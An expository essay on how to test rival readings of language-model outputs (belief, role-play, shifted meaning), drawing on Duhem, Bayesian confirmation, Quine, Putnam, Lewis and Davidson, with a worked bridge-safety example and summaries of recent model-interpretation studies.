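# Testing rival interpretations of what language models mean and believe

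## Why evidence about meaning must itself be interpreted

A large language model is a computer program that produces text. Developers build one by adjusting a very large set of numbers until the program predicts well how human writing continues. People now use these programs to answer questions, write software and give advice. Their sentences are usually good English. Researchers in philosophy, linguistics and machine learning have begun to test by experiment whether a program means by its sentences what an English speaker would mean, and whether it believes any of them. Every such test produces another sentence, a choice, or a pattern of numbers inside the program, which a person then has to interpret.

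Suppose an engineer gives a language model a road bridge's inspection file and asks, "Is the bridge safe?" The model answers "No". She can interpret this answer in at least three ways. Each is a *reading*, a hypothesis about what the output means and what attitude, if any, it expresses.

On the *belief reading*, "No" has its ordinary meaning and expresses what the model takes to be true, that the bridge is not safe. On the *role reading*, "No" still has its ordinary meaning, but it is what a character, or a speaker the model imitates, would say. For example, the instructions may cast the model as a nervous inspector, who would tend to call bridges unsafe. On the *shifted-meaning reading*, some word in the exchange lacks its ordinary meaning. If the model uses "safe" to mean "free of any recorded defect", then "No" may mean only that a sound bridge has a patch of rust.

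The engineer would act differently under each reading. She might close the bridge if she accepts the belief reading, rewrite her instructions if she accepts the role reading, or ask about load limits instead of safety if she accepts the shifted-meaning reading.

### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, such as the "No" about the bridge, adds it to the text and runs the computation again.

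The computation runs through layers of connected units, and the strength of each connection is a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that in pre-training, developers expose the model to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. The weights then stay the same from one question to the next. *Activations* are the numbers that the layers compute while processing a particular text, so they differ between the bridge file and a cake recipe. Researchers who can run the model themselves can record or change its activations.

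A model fresh from pre-training continues text of any kind. Given the engineer's question, it might add four more questions, as if completing a form. Developers therefore *fine-tune* it, by training it further on a smaller body of chosen material or by rewarding the kinds of output they want. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the result as a character. In this account, a model learns to simulate many speakers in pre-training, and later training refines one of them, "the Assistant", whom the user then talks to. This is a very general form of the role reading. It leaves room for belief of a sort, since Marks and colleagues think it sensible to ascribe beliefs to the Assistant, as a reader does to a person in a novel, but potentially fraught to ascribe them to the underlying model. They are unsure how much of an AI assistant's behaviour their account covers.

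Many recent models write a *reasoning trace* before the final answer. Before answering "No" about the bridge, the model might write that the file lists cracks in two bearings and that cracked bearings can fail. The trace may not record why the model gave that answer, since the model generates it token by token, just as it does the answer. Marks and colleagues leave open whether models treat the trace as part of the Assistant's behaviour or as computation that helps to simulate the Assistant. The trace and the answer can also disagree. In one of their examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 was asked "Is 3 + 5 = 8?" and wrote a trace confirming the sum. Its answer then opened with "No", called the sum incorrect, and reversed itself a line later. They attribute this to a strong bias towards "No" on yes/no questions about basic arithmetic. A similar bias could also produce a "No" about a bridge.

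To believe that a bridge is unsafe is to take it as true that the bridge is unsafe. *Are language models rational?* (2024) stresses that truth is the standard by which a belief succeeds or fails. A false belief is defective in a way that a false line in a play is not. *Credence* is degree of belief, usually expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Two engineers may both believe that the bridge is unsafe, one with credence 0.9 and the other with 0.999, but only the first might cross it for a large enough sum.

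The probability a model gives a token concerns which token comes next, so it can differ from the model's credence in a claim. A model imitating a nervous bridge inspector could give "No" a probability of 0.9 whatever its own credence about the bridge, supposing it has one. A useful answer doesn't establish that the model has a belief either. *Are language models rational?* distinguishes a model knowing something from people learning it by using the model. People learning it requires only that the model store the information somewhere in its internal states.

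### Asking the model what it means

The engineer may ask, "Do you mean that?" If the model answers "Yes", that answer is one more output to interpret, and all three readings can explain it. If "No" expressed a belief, "Yes" confirms it. If the model was playing a nervous inspector when it said "No", "Yes" fits the same role, because an inspector who condemns a bridge will say that he means it. And if "safe" had a shifted meaning in the first exchange, "Yes" confirms the first answer in that same shifted sense.

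Philosophers considered this proposal long before language models existed, in the case of a translator who faces a wholly unknown language. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains why the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought the translator could not simply ask a native speaker what a word refers to. She must first put her question into the speaker's language, and in doing so she assumes translations that are themselves in dispute.

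The belief reading and the role reading differ more over the act of speaking than over vocabulary. *Assertion and Belief* (Zheng, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies sentences such as "The skywalk is safe, but I do not believe it is". Both halves could be true together, but the whole sounds absurd as a sincere statement because a speaker who asserts something represents herself as believing it. Someone who only reads words aloud makes no such commitment. In the experiment, a speaker named Robin either sincerely makes a statement of this form or reads its first half from a school worksheet and adds the disclaimer as her own comment. Across 12 models, the reading-aloud story raised the share of judgements that Robin made sense by an average of 53 percentage points when the models wrote reasoning traces and 40 when they did not. Ordinary coherent sentences gained only 6 and 15 points. So models'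 judgements about Robin respond to the difference between asserting and reciting, but this does not show which of the two a model is doing when it answers the engineer. Its saying "I am asserting this" would not settle the question, because it could be reciting that too.

Follow-up questions produce informative differences. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had models speak as historical figures such as Darwin. They inserted into the model's own turn a claim that the figure would have accepted but that is now known to be false, then challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Llama 3.3 70B, lightly fine-tuned on 300 in-character answers, stood by such claims 14.2% of the time. A version with more intensive character training stood by them 62.3% of the time. The second version may believe the claims more deeply,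 or it may have learned the role more thoroughly, since the real Darwin would also have defended his opinions.

### Predictions need auxiliary assumptions

The engineer could test what the model does instead of asking it questions. She gives it the same file and asks it to plan a lorry route. The shortest road crosses the bridge, so if the model believes the bridge is unsafe, the route should avoid it. But the belief reading predicts this only if the model also plans for the lorry's safe arrival and not only for speed, connects the crossing on the map with the bridge in the file, and uses the same belief in planning as in answering. These are *auxiliary assumptions*, further claims that a reading needs in order to predict the result of a test. If the route crosses the bridge, the engineer can reject the belief reading or any one of these assumptions.

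Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and historian of science, made this point about physics in *The Aim and Structure of Physical Theory* (English translation 1954). A physicist derives a prediction from the hypothesis under test together with a group of other theories, including theories of the instruments. A failed prediction shows that at least one member of the group is false, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* quotes the passage at length.

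Blaming an auxiliary assumption can be the right response to a failed prediction. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's mechanics predicted, astronomers kept the mechanics and dropped the assumption that there were only seven planets. Calculations by Adams and Leverrier led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers also postulated a new planet, Vulcan, to explain an irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but this failed, and a satisfactory explanation came only with Einstein's general relativity. Astronomers could not have told from the failed predictions alone which case called for a new planet and which for new physics.

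Duhem thought the problem serious only for physics. He held that in sciences mathematical theory had not yet reached, comparing a theory with the facts follows very simple rules, which Claude Bernard had condensed into advice to keep one's mind free of fixed ideas. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that later philosophers have mostly disagreed, since even a test of what one gene does depends on many assumptions about what genes are and how to identify them. Tests of language models also depend on prior assumptions, because an engineer could not infer a belief from a lorry route without them.

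### Describing the evidence before interpreting it

In Duhem's account, the physicist relies on other theories twice, once to derive the prediction and once to interpret the experiment's result. The second use is easy to overlook with language models because their output is in words people already understand. The statement "The model denied that the bridge is safe" assumes that "safe" has its ordinary meaning and that the model, rather than a character, denied it. "After this prompt, the model produced the token 'No'" makes neither assumption and is therefore a *neutral description*, which supporters of every rival reading can accept.

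The same distinction applies to the figures from Sturgeon and colleagues. The 14.2% comes from strings of text and a second language model's verdicts on whether each string stood by the original claim. Everyone can accept that those strings and verdicts occurred, but calling them a measure of belief is an interpretation, and Sturgeon and colleagues say that they use "belief" as an operational shorthand. Their internal measurements also need interpretation. These come from *probes*, small classifiers that predict a property such as truth from a model's activations. A low score for the sentence "The bridge is safe" is a neutral fact, but it takes an inference to conclude that the model represents the bridge as unsafe. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may respond to something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text.

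A neutral description still rests on some theory, at least the assumption that the computer logged the output correctly. It only has to be neutral between the interpretations being tested. A researcher who writes "the model lied" because the final answer contradicts the reasoning trace has already decided what both texts mean and which one expresses a belief. The researcher can hardly use the episode as evidence for that decision.

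### Underdetermination and indeterminacy

Evidence *underdetermines* a choice between readings when it does not settle which is right, even if one of them is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. The total rules out six oranges, but it fits both one orange with eight apples and two oranges with six apples. There is still a fact about what the person bought, and looking in the shopping bag would settle it.

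Underdetermination can arise from either outcome of the lorry test. If the route crosses the bridge, the engineer does not know which of her assumptions to give up. Philosophers call this holist underdetermination. If the route avoids the bridge, the result fits both the belief reading and a role reading on which the nervous inspector also plans the journey. Philosophers call this contrastive underdetermination, because the evidence does not favour one hypothesis over its rivals. Either kind may be temporary. Larry Laudan objected that defenders of sweeping claims about underdetermination treat every logically possible response to the evidence as equally reasonable, when ordinary standards of good reasoning rule many of them out.

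*Indeterminacy* is a stronger claim, that there is no fact about which of several readings is right. If the model's "safe" were indeterminate between two meanings, there would be no true one for further tests to find. Quine held that translation is indeterminate in this sense, and Hilary Putnam argued from mathematical logic for a related conclusion about reference. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Noam Chomsky objected to Quine that a translator faces only the underdetermination found in every science. A tie in the evidence does not by itself establish indeterminacy, since the shopping bag example also produces a tie.

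### What one test can and cannot change

Someone who accepts that there is a fact to find can use probability theory to calculate how far a test should change their view. *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem* (Dorling, 1982) applies this method to hypotheses that can be tested only together, and computes how the probability of each should change. The probability of a hypothesis before the test is called its *prior*. Bayes' rule multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the observed result if that hypothesis is true, then divides by the sum of these products for all the hypotheses. This gives the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis after the test.

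Suppose the engineer's instructions cast the model as a nervous inspector, and she considers only the belief reading and the role reading, each with prior 0.5. Under the belief reading, the model plans a route that avoids the bridge with probability 0.9. The role reading has two versions. In the unadjusted version, with prior 0.4, the inspector answers direct questions but has little influence on route planning, so a detour has probability 0.15. In the adjusted version, with prior 0.1, the inspector also governs the planning, and a detour has probability 0.9. The model then plans a detour.

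| Reading | Prior | Probability of a detour | Product | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief reading | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Role reading, adjusted | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| Role reading, unadjusted | 0.4 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The products add up to 0.60, and dividing each by 0.60 gives the last column. The test lowers the probability of the unadjusted version from 0.4 to 0.10, and that of the role reading as a whole from 0.5 to 0.25. But the ratio of the belief reading to the adjusted version is still 5 to 1 (0.75 to 0.15), as it was before the test. The detour was equally probable under both, so the rule multiplied both by the same number.

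Repeating the test does not help with this. If each new detour is independent of the others on every reading, the probability of the unadjusted version falls towards zero, and that of the belief reading rises towards five sixths (about 0.83) but never exceeds it, however many lorries the model sends on detours.

A result changes the ratio only if the belief reading and the adjusted version give it different probabilities. The engineer might delete the line about the nervous inspector and ask for a route again. Suppose the belief reading still gives a detour a probability of 0.9, while the adjusted version gives it only 0.3 without the inspector. A detour would then raise the ratio from 5:1 to 15:1, and a route over the bridge would lower it to 5:7, which favors the adjusted version. A defender of the role reading could reply that fine-tuning had instilled the inspector, so deleting the line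 changes nothing. That is another version of the role reading, and it needs its own prior, based on how plausible it was before anyone saw the result.

A reason to change the priors can also move the ratio, but Bayes' rule does not supply one. This limitation is contentious in the literature. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against those who think Duhem's problem has no solution, and proposes a different Bayesian one. In the engineer's case, a reason could come from how other models behave. The lightly trained characters that Sturgeon and colleagues studied usually gave way when challenged. This gives her some reason to think that an inspector created by one line of instructions would not last into route planning, and so to keep the adjusted version's prior low. If she then learned that the developers had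 put her model through intensive character training as a cautious inspector, she should raise that prior, and the lead of 5 to 1 would shrink without any new test of the model.

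## Arguments that some readings fit all possible evidence

The engineer could test the belief reading against the adjusted role reading by deleting the line about the nervous inspector, because the two readings gave different probabilities for what would happen. Quine argued that for some pairs of interpretations no such test exists. If two readings give the same probability to every possible observation, Bayes' rule leaves the ratio of their probabilities at its prior value, however many tests anyone runs.

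### Quine's translator

Quine presented the case in *Word and Object* (1960) and returned to it in "Ontological Relativity" (1968). A translator meets a man whose language is entirely unknown to her. A rabbit runs past and he says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "Lo, a rabbit", because that is what she would have said. To test the guess, she needs his words for yes and no. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, she has worked out that these are "Evet" and "York". She points to a rabbit of a different colour and asks "Gavagai?", and he answers "Evet". When she asks again in front of an owl, he answers "York".

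From trials like these she learns the *stimulus meaning* of "Gavagai", which consists of the stimulations that would prompt the speaker to assent to it and those that would prompt him to dissent. A stimulation is what reaches the senses, such as a pattern of light on the eye, rather than the rabbit itself. Quine chose stimulations because he held that all information about the world arrives through the sense organs. If each stimulation would prompt the translator to give the same verdict on "Lo, a rabbit" as the speaker gives on "Gavagai", the two sentences have the same stimulus meaning.

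This match between sentences does not settle what the word "gavagai" refers to. An undetached rabbit part, such as an ear still on the rabbit, is present whenever a rabbit is. A second translator could therefore write "Lo, an undetached rabbit part", and every answer of "Evet" or "Yok" would support his translation as much as hers.

She might try to refute him by pointing first to the rabbit's ear, then to its foot, and asking "Is this gavagai the same as that gavagai?" If the speaker answers "Evet", that seems to favour whole rabbits, because the ear and the foot are different parts of one rabbit. But to ask the question she had to assume a translation of the speaker's expression for "is the same as". The second translator takes that expression to mean "is part of the same rabbit as", so "Evet" is also the right answer on his translation.

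The argument so far shows only that the evidence underdetermines the translation. To reach indeterminacy, Quine added the premise that the physical facts settle whatever facts there are, and that the physical facts relevant to translation are facts about what speakers would assent to and dissent from. If two translations fit all those facts, nothing else could make one correct and the other incorrect. Quine's student Donald Davidson agreed that rival interpretations would remain, but denied that this leaves no fact about meaning.

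A critic can also deny that only behaviour counts as evidence. Gross (2012) suggests in *Davidson, first-person authority, and the evidence for semantics* that psycholinguistics and the neuroscience of language supply evidence that neither an observer of behaviour nor the speaker has. For a language model, the nearest equivalent would be its activations.

### Translating whole sentences

The rabbit translations differ in what they refer to but not in when they are true, since "Lo, a rabbit" is true on exactly the occasions when "Lo, an undetached rabbit part" is. In "On the Reasons for Indeterminacy of Translation" (1970), Quine argued for the stronger conclusion that a sentence can be true on one acceptable translation and false on another.

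The argument starts from the underdetermination of scientific theories. Suppose two theories of space fit every measurement that anyone could make. In theory A, space is curved, while in theory B, space is flat but a force distorts every ruler and light ray just enough to make it look curved. The translator has already matched all of the foreign speaker's sentences about observable events with her own. She can then translate one of his theoretical sentences as either "Space is curved" or "Space is flat", as long as she translates his other theoretical sentences in a way that keeps his predictions the same. If she accepts theory A herself, she will count his sentence as true on the first translation and false on the second.

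Chomsky saw the indeterminacy of translation as only ordinary scientific underdetermination. Quine answered that even after the translator has chosen theory A, and with it everything she counts as a physical fact, she can still translate the sentence either way.

This argument is weaker than the one about rabbits. Quine supported it with general considerations about theories rather than a worked case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Robert Kirk's objection that it either relies on the rabbit argument or fails. The matches between observation sentences leave the rest of the translation indeterminate only if those matches are the only facts about translation, and Kirk thought that assuming this already assumes indeterminacy. Quine later almost gave up the claim that two theories can fit all the same evidence and still contradict each other. Without that claim, the argument doesn't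 show that a sentence can be true on one translation and false on another.

### Moving every referent at once

The second translator had to change his translation of "is the same as" to keep his translation of "gavagai". A more general method makes all the necessary changes at once. It uses a *permutation*, a rule that replaces each object in a collection with an object from that collection, with no two objects getting the same replacement.

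For example, a small language for describing three bridges, a, b and c, might have a name for each bridge and two predicates. The *extension* of a predicate is the set of things it applies to, or the set of pairs for a predicate like "is longer than". The permutation replaces a with b, b with c, and c with a.

| Expression | Ordinary reference | Permuted reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Ashford" | a | b |
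| "Burton" | b | c |
| "Colne" | c | a |
| "is safe" | a and b | b and c |
| "is longer than" | a than b, b than c, a than c | b than c, c than a, b than a |

On the ordinary reading, "Ashford is safe" is true because "Ashford" refers to a, which is one of the safe bridges. On the permuted reading, "Ashford" refers to b, and b is in the new extension of "is safe", so the sentence is still true. "Colne is safe" is false on both readings. "Colne" refers to c on the ordinary reading and to a on the permuted one, and neither bridge is in the extension of "is safe" for that reading. "Burton is longer than Colne" is true on both readings, because the old extension of "is longer than" contains the pair (b, c) and the new one contains the pair (c, a).

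The same holds for every sentence of the language. The permutation moves names and extensions together, so each simple sentence keeps its truth value. Sentences built with "not" or "and" keep theirs too, because their truth depends only on the truth of their parts. "Some bridge is not safe" is still true, but because of a rather than c. "Is the same as" keeps its ordinary meaning, because two names refer to the same bridge after the permutation only if they did before.

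The reinterpretation has to change the names and the predicate together. If it changes what the names refer to but keeps the old extension of "is safe", "Burton is safe" becomes a false statement about c, and anyone who knows the bridges can notice the error.

The two readings must also agree when the bridges change. We can call a bridge *safe by proxy* if the bridge it replaces is safe. Then b is safe by proxy when a is safe, c when b is safe, and a when c is safe. On the permuted reading, "Ashford is safe" means that b is safe by proxy, so it is true exactly when a is safe. If a flood makes a unsafe, the sentence becomes false on both readings at the same time.

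### Putnam's argument from logic

In logic, a *model* of a theory (unrelated to a language model) is a collection of objects, assigned to the theory's words in a way that makes all its sentences true. Putnam (1980), in *Models and Reality*, asks what could make one model the intended one. He imagines an ideal scientific theory that is consistent and agrees with every observation people could make. A theorem of Kurt Gödel's guarantees that a consistent theory of the relevant kind has a model. Putnam takes such a model and replaces each stand-in for an observable thing with the thing itself. The altered model makes the whole theory true and applies words such as "red" correctly to everything observable, but "electron" may refer to any objects that keep the theory true. If only theory and observation fix reference, this interpretation is as good as the one the scientists thought they had. When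 Putnam counts only sensations as observations, "cat" and "dog" also refer to different things in different models.

David Lewis (1984) pointed out in *Putnam's Paradox* that the argument needs very little logic. If one interpretation makes a theory true, so does any copy with the same structure, and such a copy exists as long as the world contains enough things. The permuted bridges are one such copy.

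Putnam argues that a causal theory of reference does not rule out the permuted reading, because it is "just adding more theory". On such a theory, "Ashford" refers to a because a surveyor stood in front of a and wrote that name on a plan. If we add the sentence "Ashford caused the surveyor to write 'Ashford'" to the bridge language, it is true on both readings. On the ordinary reading, "caused" relates a to the writing on the plan. On the permuted reading, "caused" relates b to the writing, and "Ashford" refers to b. The sentence "'Ashford' refers to Ashford" stays true if "refers" is reinterpreted in the same way.

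Putnam also applied the argument to computers. Many cognitive psychologists of the time thought of the brain as a computer that works in an inner language, sometimes called mentalese. Putnam argued that a program for using such a language deals only with what is inside the computer, so it cannot determine which outside things the inner symbols stand for.

Putnam used the argument against a form of realism, the view that even an ideal theory might be false. He thought the trouble began when philosophers supposed that the use of a language could be complete without giving it an interpretation. "Either the use already fixes the 'interpretation' or nothing can", he wrote. He proposed that understanding a language means mastering ways of verifying its sentences, and that reading "cat" as referring to dogs is wrong simply because speakers do not intend it.

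### Replies to Quine and Putnam

Gareth Evans (1975) and Jerry Fodor in the 1990s developed the objection behind the translator's question about the ear and the foot. In Evans's version, which concerns predication, the foreign speaker uses "blap" for white things. If "gavagai" refers to rabbit parts, he should assent to "blap gavagai" when he sees a brown rabbit with a white foot, because the foot is a white rabbit part. If he dissents, the second translator must also change his translation of "blap", perhaps to "part of a white animal", but that will not work when the speaker calls a sheet of paper "blap". Fodor's version joins two predicates. An ear on a living rabbit is both an ear and an undetached rabbit part, so a speaker who meant rabbit parts should accept that something is both an ear and a gavagai.

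According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Mark Richard and Christopher Hookway defend Quine by arguing that a translator can always make another adjustment, however odd the result. Evans and Fodor at least show that each adjustment creates difficulties elsewhere in the language. But their objection does not apply to the permuted reading of the bridge language, where each word contributes the same thing to every sentence it appears in and no combination of words gives a wrong result.

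John Searle (1987) objected that people know what they mean by "rabbit" without watching themselves assent and dissent. If Quine's argument implies that there is nothing for them to know, Searle would reject the argument's restriction to behaviour. Gross finds a gap in a related objection to Davidson. An observer's evidence might fix everything a speaker means even though she knows what she means without using that evidence. Her self-knowledge refutes indeterminacy only if it could conflict with what a perfect observer would conclude, and that requires a separate argument. She also cannot exclude the permuted reading by stating what she means. The sentence "By 'Ashford' I mean Ashford" is true on that reading, because both uses of the name refer to b.

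Lewis gives the most direct answer to the "just more theory" reply. A causal constraint on reference requires an interpretation to respect the actual causes, not merely to make a sentence about causes true. Bridge b did not cause the surveyor to write anything, so the permuted reading breaks the constraint whatever the word "caused" refers to. Lewis concedes that a sceptic can keep asking what the words of this answer refer to, and cannot lose as long as such questions are allowed. He denies that this matters, since a person can state the correct constraint and still be unable to win the debate.

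Lewis's own constraint concerns the things referred to, not their causes. In a broad sense of "property", any collection of things shares one, however miscellaneous the collection. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to David Lewis's Metaphysics*, he complained that such properties "carve reality at the joints—and everywhere else as well". *Natural* properties mark real similarities, and naturalness comes in degrees. Silver things have more in common than metal things, which have more in common than green things. "Grue" things, which are green if examined before a certain date and otherwise blue, have even less in common. For Lewis, the correct interpretation best balances the naturalness of the referents against the truth of the speakers' beliefs. Being safe by proxy is not very natural, since a bridge that is about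 to collapse can have this property.

Appealing to naturalness is less effective against Quine's argument. Lewis allows in a footnote that undetached rabbit parts are only a little less eligible to be referents than rabbits, if they are less eligible at all. He expects some mild indeterminacy to remain.

J. Robert G. Williams raised a more serious difficulty in 2007. Lewis ranks a property by how long its definition is in terms of the most natural properties, which he takes to be those of fundamental physics, and the definition of "cat" would be very long. But a consistent theory also has a model made entirely of numbers, and the properties it assigns to words may have shorter definitions. The constraint could then favour a reading on which people who seem to be discussing cats are discussing arithmetic. *No Work For a Theory of Universals* tries to rebuild Lewis's account of reference, among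 others, without perfectly natural properties. Because Williams's difficulty is specifically about naturalness, it does not affect Lewis's point that obeying a constraint takes more than making a statement of it true, which is why the "just more theory" reply fails.

### Which rivals matter to a listener

Two readings that assign different meanings to a speaker's words are *harmless rivals* if they agree on when each sentence is true, and *consequential rivals* if they disagree on at least one sentence. Reading a word as "rabbit" and reading it as "undetached rabbit part" gives harmless rivals, and so does any permutation carried through as described above. Quine's argument about whole sentences, if correct, shows that there are also consequential rivals.

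Putnam's paper contains both kinds. Besides the exchange of cats and dogs, he discusses the set theory axiom V = L, that every set comes from a certain step-by-step construction. The standard axioms do not settle whether it is true. Putnam proves that it holds in a model that also gives every physical measurement its correct value. Two readings of scientific language could therefore fit every measurement but differ on whether this axiom is true.

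Suppose the engineer's files cover 100 bridges, 20 of which are too weak to carry a lorry. The files record a defect for all 20 weak bridges and for 30 strong ones. The model tells her that a bridge picked at random is not safe, and she assumes the sentence is true. If "safe" means "strong enough to carry a lorry", the bridge is certainly weak. If "safe" means "free of any recorded defect", the bridge is one of 50, and the probability that it is weak is only 20/50, or 0.4. The engineer has to choose between these two readings before she closes a road. She can ignore a permuted version of the first reading, because it makes the sentence true in exactly the same cases and so also implies that the bridge is certainly weak.

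She can also test this choice by asking about a strong bridge whose file records rust on the railings. If the model answers truthfully from the file, one reading predicts "safe" and the other predicts "not safe". Quine's and Putnam's arguments do not apply to these two readings, because they concern rivals that agree about everything observable.

A testable difference between two readings is easy to mistake for Quine's problem. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, Demichelis (2024) argues that machine-learning systems face the inscrutability of reference. One of his examples is an image classifier that learned from photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, and came to treat snow as the sign of a wolf. He compares it with the translator who cannot tell what "gavagai" refers to. But wolves and snow can occur apart, unlike rabbits and undetached rabbit parts, so a photograph of a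 wolf on grass, or of snow without a wolf, would show which of the two the label depends on. Demichelis also describes software that estimates which parts of an image led to a label, which could also help settle the question.

The belief reading and the role reading give the words the same meaning, so they are not rivals of either kind. They disagree about whether the model expresses something it believes when it says "The bridge is not safe." The answer can change what the engineer should expect of the bridge, and no permutation of referents affects it.

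### Aligning two models without paired examples

Quine's translator could match sentences only because she and the speaker were looking at the same rabbit. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that matches two models' representations without any shared examples. These representations are *embeddings*, lists of numbers that a model produces to represent whole texts. A good embedding model gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings, but two models may represent the same text by completely different numbers, much as two mapmakers might use unrelated coordinates for the same place.

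The researchers took a million short passages for one model and a different million for the other, all from a collection of search queries and Wikipedia answers. They then trained a translator, called vec2vec, to turn the first model's embeddings into embeddings for the second. No passage appeared in both sets, so the translator could not learn from examples of correct translations. The training rewarded it for three things:

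- its output resembled the second model's embeddings closely enough to fool a network trained to tell them apart
- translating an embedding into the other model's numbers and back returned roughly the original
- the pattern of similarities between texts fitted the pattern in the second model.

To test the result, Jha and colleagues translated the embeddings of 65,536 new passages, in batches of 8,192. They checked whether each translation was closer to the second model's embedding of the same passage than to any other embedding in the batch. For pairs of text models built on different underlying networks, between 82% and 100% of translations passed this test. Without translation, about 0% of the first model's embeddings passed. In one pair of models, removing the reward for preserving similarities cut the success rate from 91% to 0%, although removing some other parts of the training did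 the same. Training was unstable, and the researchers kept the best of several attempts.

The method worked less well on unfamiliar material. With medical records, the rate for models built on different networks ranged from 1% to 60%. With a model trained partly on images, it ranged from 0% to 72%. The method can therefore score high with similar models and familiar text, but those scores are not evidence that any two models will align.

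Even so, they show that relations among representations can exclude many mappings. A triangle with three equal sides fits onto a copy of itself in six ways, while a triangle with three unequal sides fits in only one. The embeddings of thousands of texts appear to form an irregular shape, like the second triangle. A mapping that sent a bridge report to the other model's position for a cake recipe would usually disturb the similarities between the report and the texts near it.

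Permuting the bridges themselves changes none of these similarities. Suppose that in both models "Ashford" refers to b, and "is safe" applies to the bridges that are safe by proxy. Every number in both models stays the same, and so does every score that Jha and colleagues would report. Their test has a known answer because they fed the same passage to both models, so they know which two embeddings come from that passage, but this doesn't establish which bridge the passage is about. To exclude the permuted reading, they would need a constraint on how words relate to things outside the models, such as Lewis's naturalness or the surveyor's encounter with the bridge.

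## Working out meanings, beliefs and desires together

Quine's translator learned about "Gavagai" from a speaker's answers, which depend on what the speaker believes as well as on what his words mean. A speaker who mistakes an owl for a rabbit in poor light will say "Gavagai". Donald Davidson put this difficulty at the centre of what he called *radical interpretation*, the task of working out a subject's meanings, beliefs and desires without assuming any of them at the start.

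### Holding belief steady to find meaning

Davidson's interpreter starts with a record of which sentences a speaker holds true, and when. Ellis reports in *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* that Davidson called holding a sentence true a "vector" of meaning and belief. A speaker holds "Ashford is safe" true because of both what the sentence means to him and what he believes about the bridge. An interpreter who knew either the meaning or the belief could infer the other, but at the start she knows neither.

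Davidson borrowed his solution from Frank Ramsey's decision theory, in which Ramsey held one unknown fixed while solving for another. The interpreter assumes, until she finds reason not to, that the speaker believes what she would believe in his position and reasons roughly as she does. This applies *charity*, the rule that an interpretation should make the subject largely right and rational. If the speaker holds "Gavagai" true whenever a rabbit passes, the interpreter assumes that he has noticed the rabbit, and she takes the sentence to be about it. She begins with sentences about things they can both observe and uses the results to interpret the rest.

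Her results take the form of a *truth theory*, which Davidson adapted from the logician Alfred Tarski. This is a finite set of rules that implies, for every sentence of the language, the conditions under which it is true. Three rules cover a scrap of the bridge language:

- "Ashford" refers to bridge a.
- "Is safe" applies to a bridge if and only if the bridge is strong enough to carry a lorry.
- A name followed by a predicate makes a true sentence if and only if the predicate applies to what the name refers to.

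Together, these rules imply that "Ashford is safe" is true if and only if a is strong enough to carry a lorry. The interpreter compares conditions like this one with the circumstances in which the speaker holds each sentence true, and revises the rules where the two don't match. The rule for "is safe" affects every sentence that contains it, so she cannot change the condition for one sentence alone. A permuted theory would pass the same comparison.

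### False belief or different meaning

Some disagreements will remain. In "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), Davidson imagines a friend who watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl". Ketches and yawls both have two masts and differ in where the smaller mast stands. The friend may have misjudged its position and so have a false belief about the boat. But if he had a clear view, he more plausibly uses "yawl" differently and has made no mistake about the boat.

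The rest of a speaker's sentences bear on this choice, as the engineer's 100 bridges show. Suppose a speaker who has read the files calls "not safe" exactly the 50 bridges with a recorded defect, 30 of which are strong. He is wrong about those 30 if "safe" means "strong enough to carry a lorry", and right about all 100 if it means "free of any recorded defect", so the second meaning seems more charitable. But he may be using "safe" in the first, ordinary sense, and a single false belief that any recorded defect makes a bridge too weak for a lorry would explain all 30 errors.

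The interpreter could ask the speaker whether a strong bridge with rusty railings can carry a lorry. "Yes" suggests that he means something different from her, and "No" suggests that he believes a mistaken generalisation, provided that "can carry a lorry" has its ordinary meaning. If she doubts that too, she needs more of his sentences. Davidson thought that an interpreter has little use for the concept of belief until she and the speaker disagree. "Error is what gives belief its point", he wrote. She attributes a false belief when reinterpreting the speaker's words would not be enough to make sense of him. If two complete interpretations explain his behaviour equally well, Davidson held that each captures all the relevant facts.

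Davidson defended charity by arguing that people can disagree only against a background of massive agreement, and that an interpreter needs the same background to identify any belief. Ellis points out that we can learn about the nature of belief from how an interpreter succeeds only if minds are the kind of thing that interpretation can reveal. He finds little argument for that premise in Davidson's work, and the argument he does find appeals to interpretation again. He leaves open whether the premise is true.

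The method faces an earlier difficulty with language models, because Davidson assumed that an interpreter can detect when a speaker holds a sentence true. An engineer can observe that a model produced "Ashford is not safe", but the belief reading and the role reading disagree about whether the model holds that sentence true, so she cannot start from what the model holds true, as Davidson's interpreter does with a speaker.

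### Adding desire

Davidson later changed the starting evidence. In "The Structure and Content of Truth" (1990), the interpreter starts by observing which of two sentences the speaker would prefer to be true. The interpreter then applies Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which a proposition's desirability is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities.

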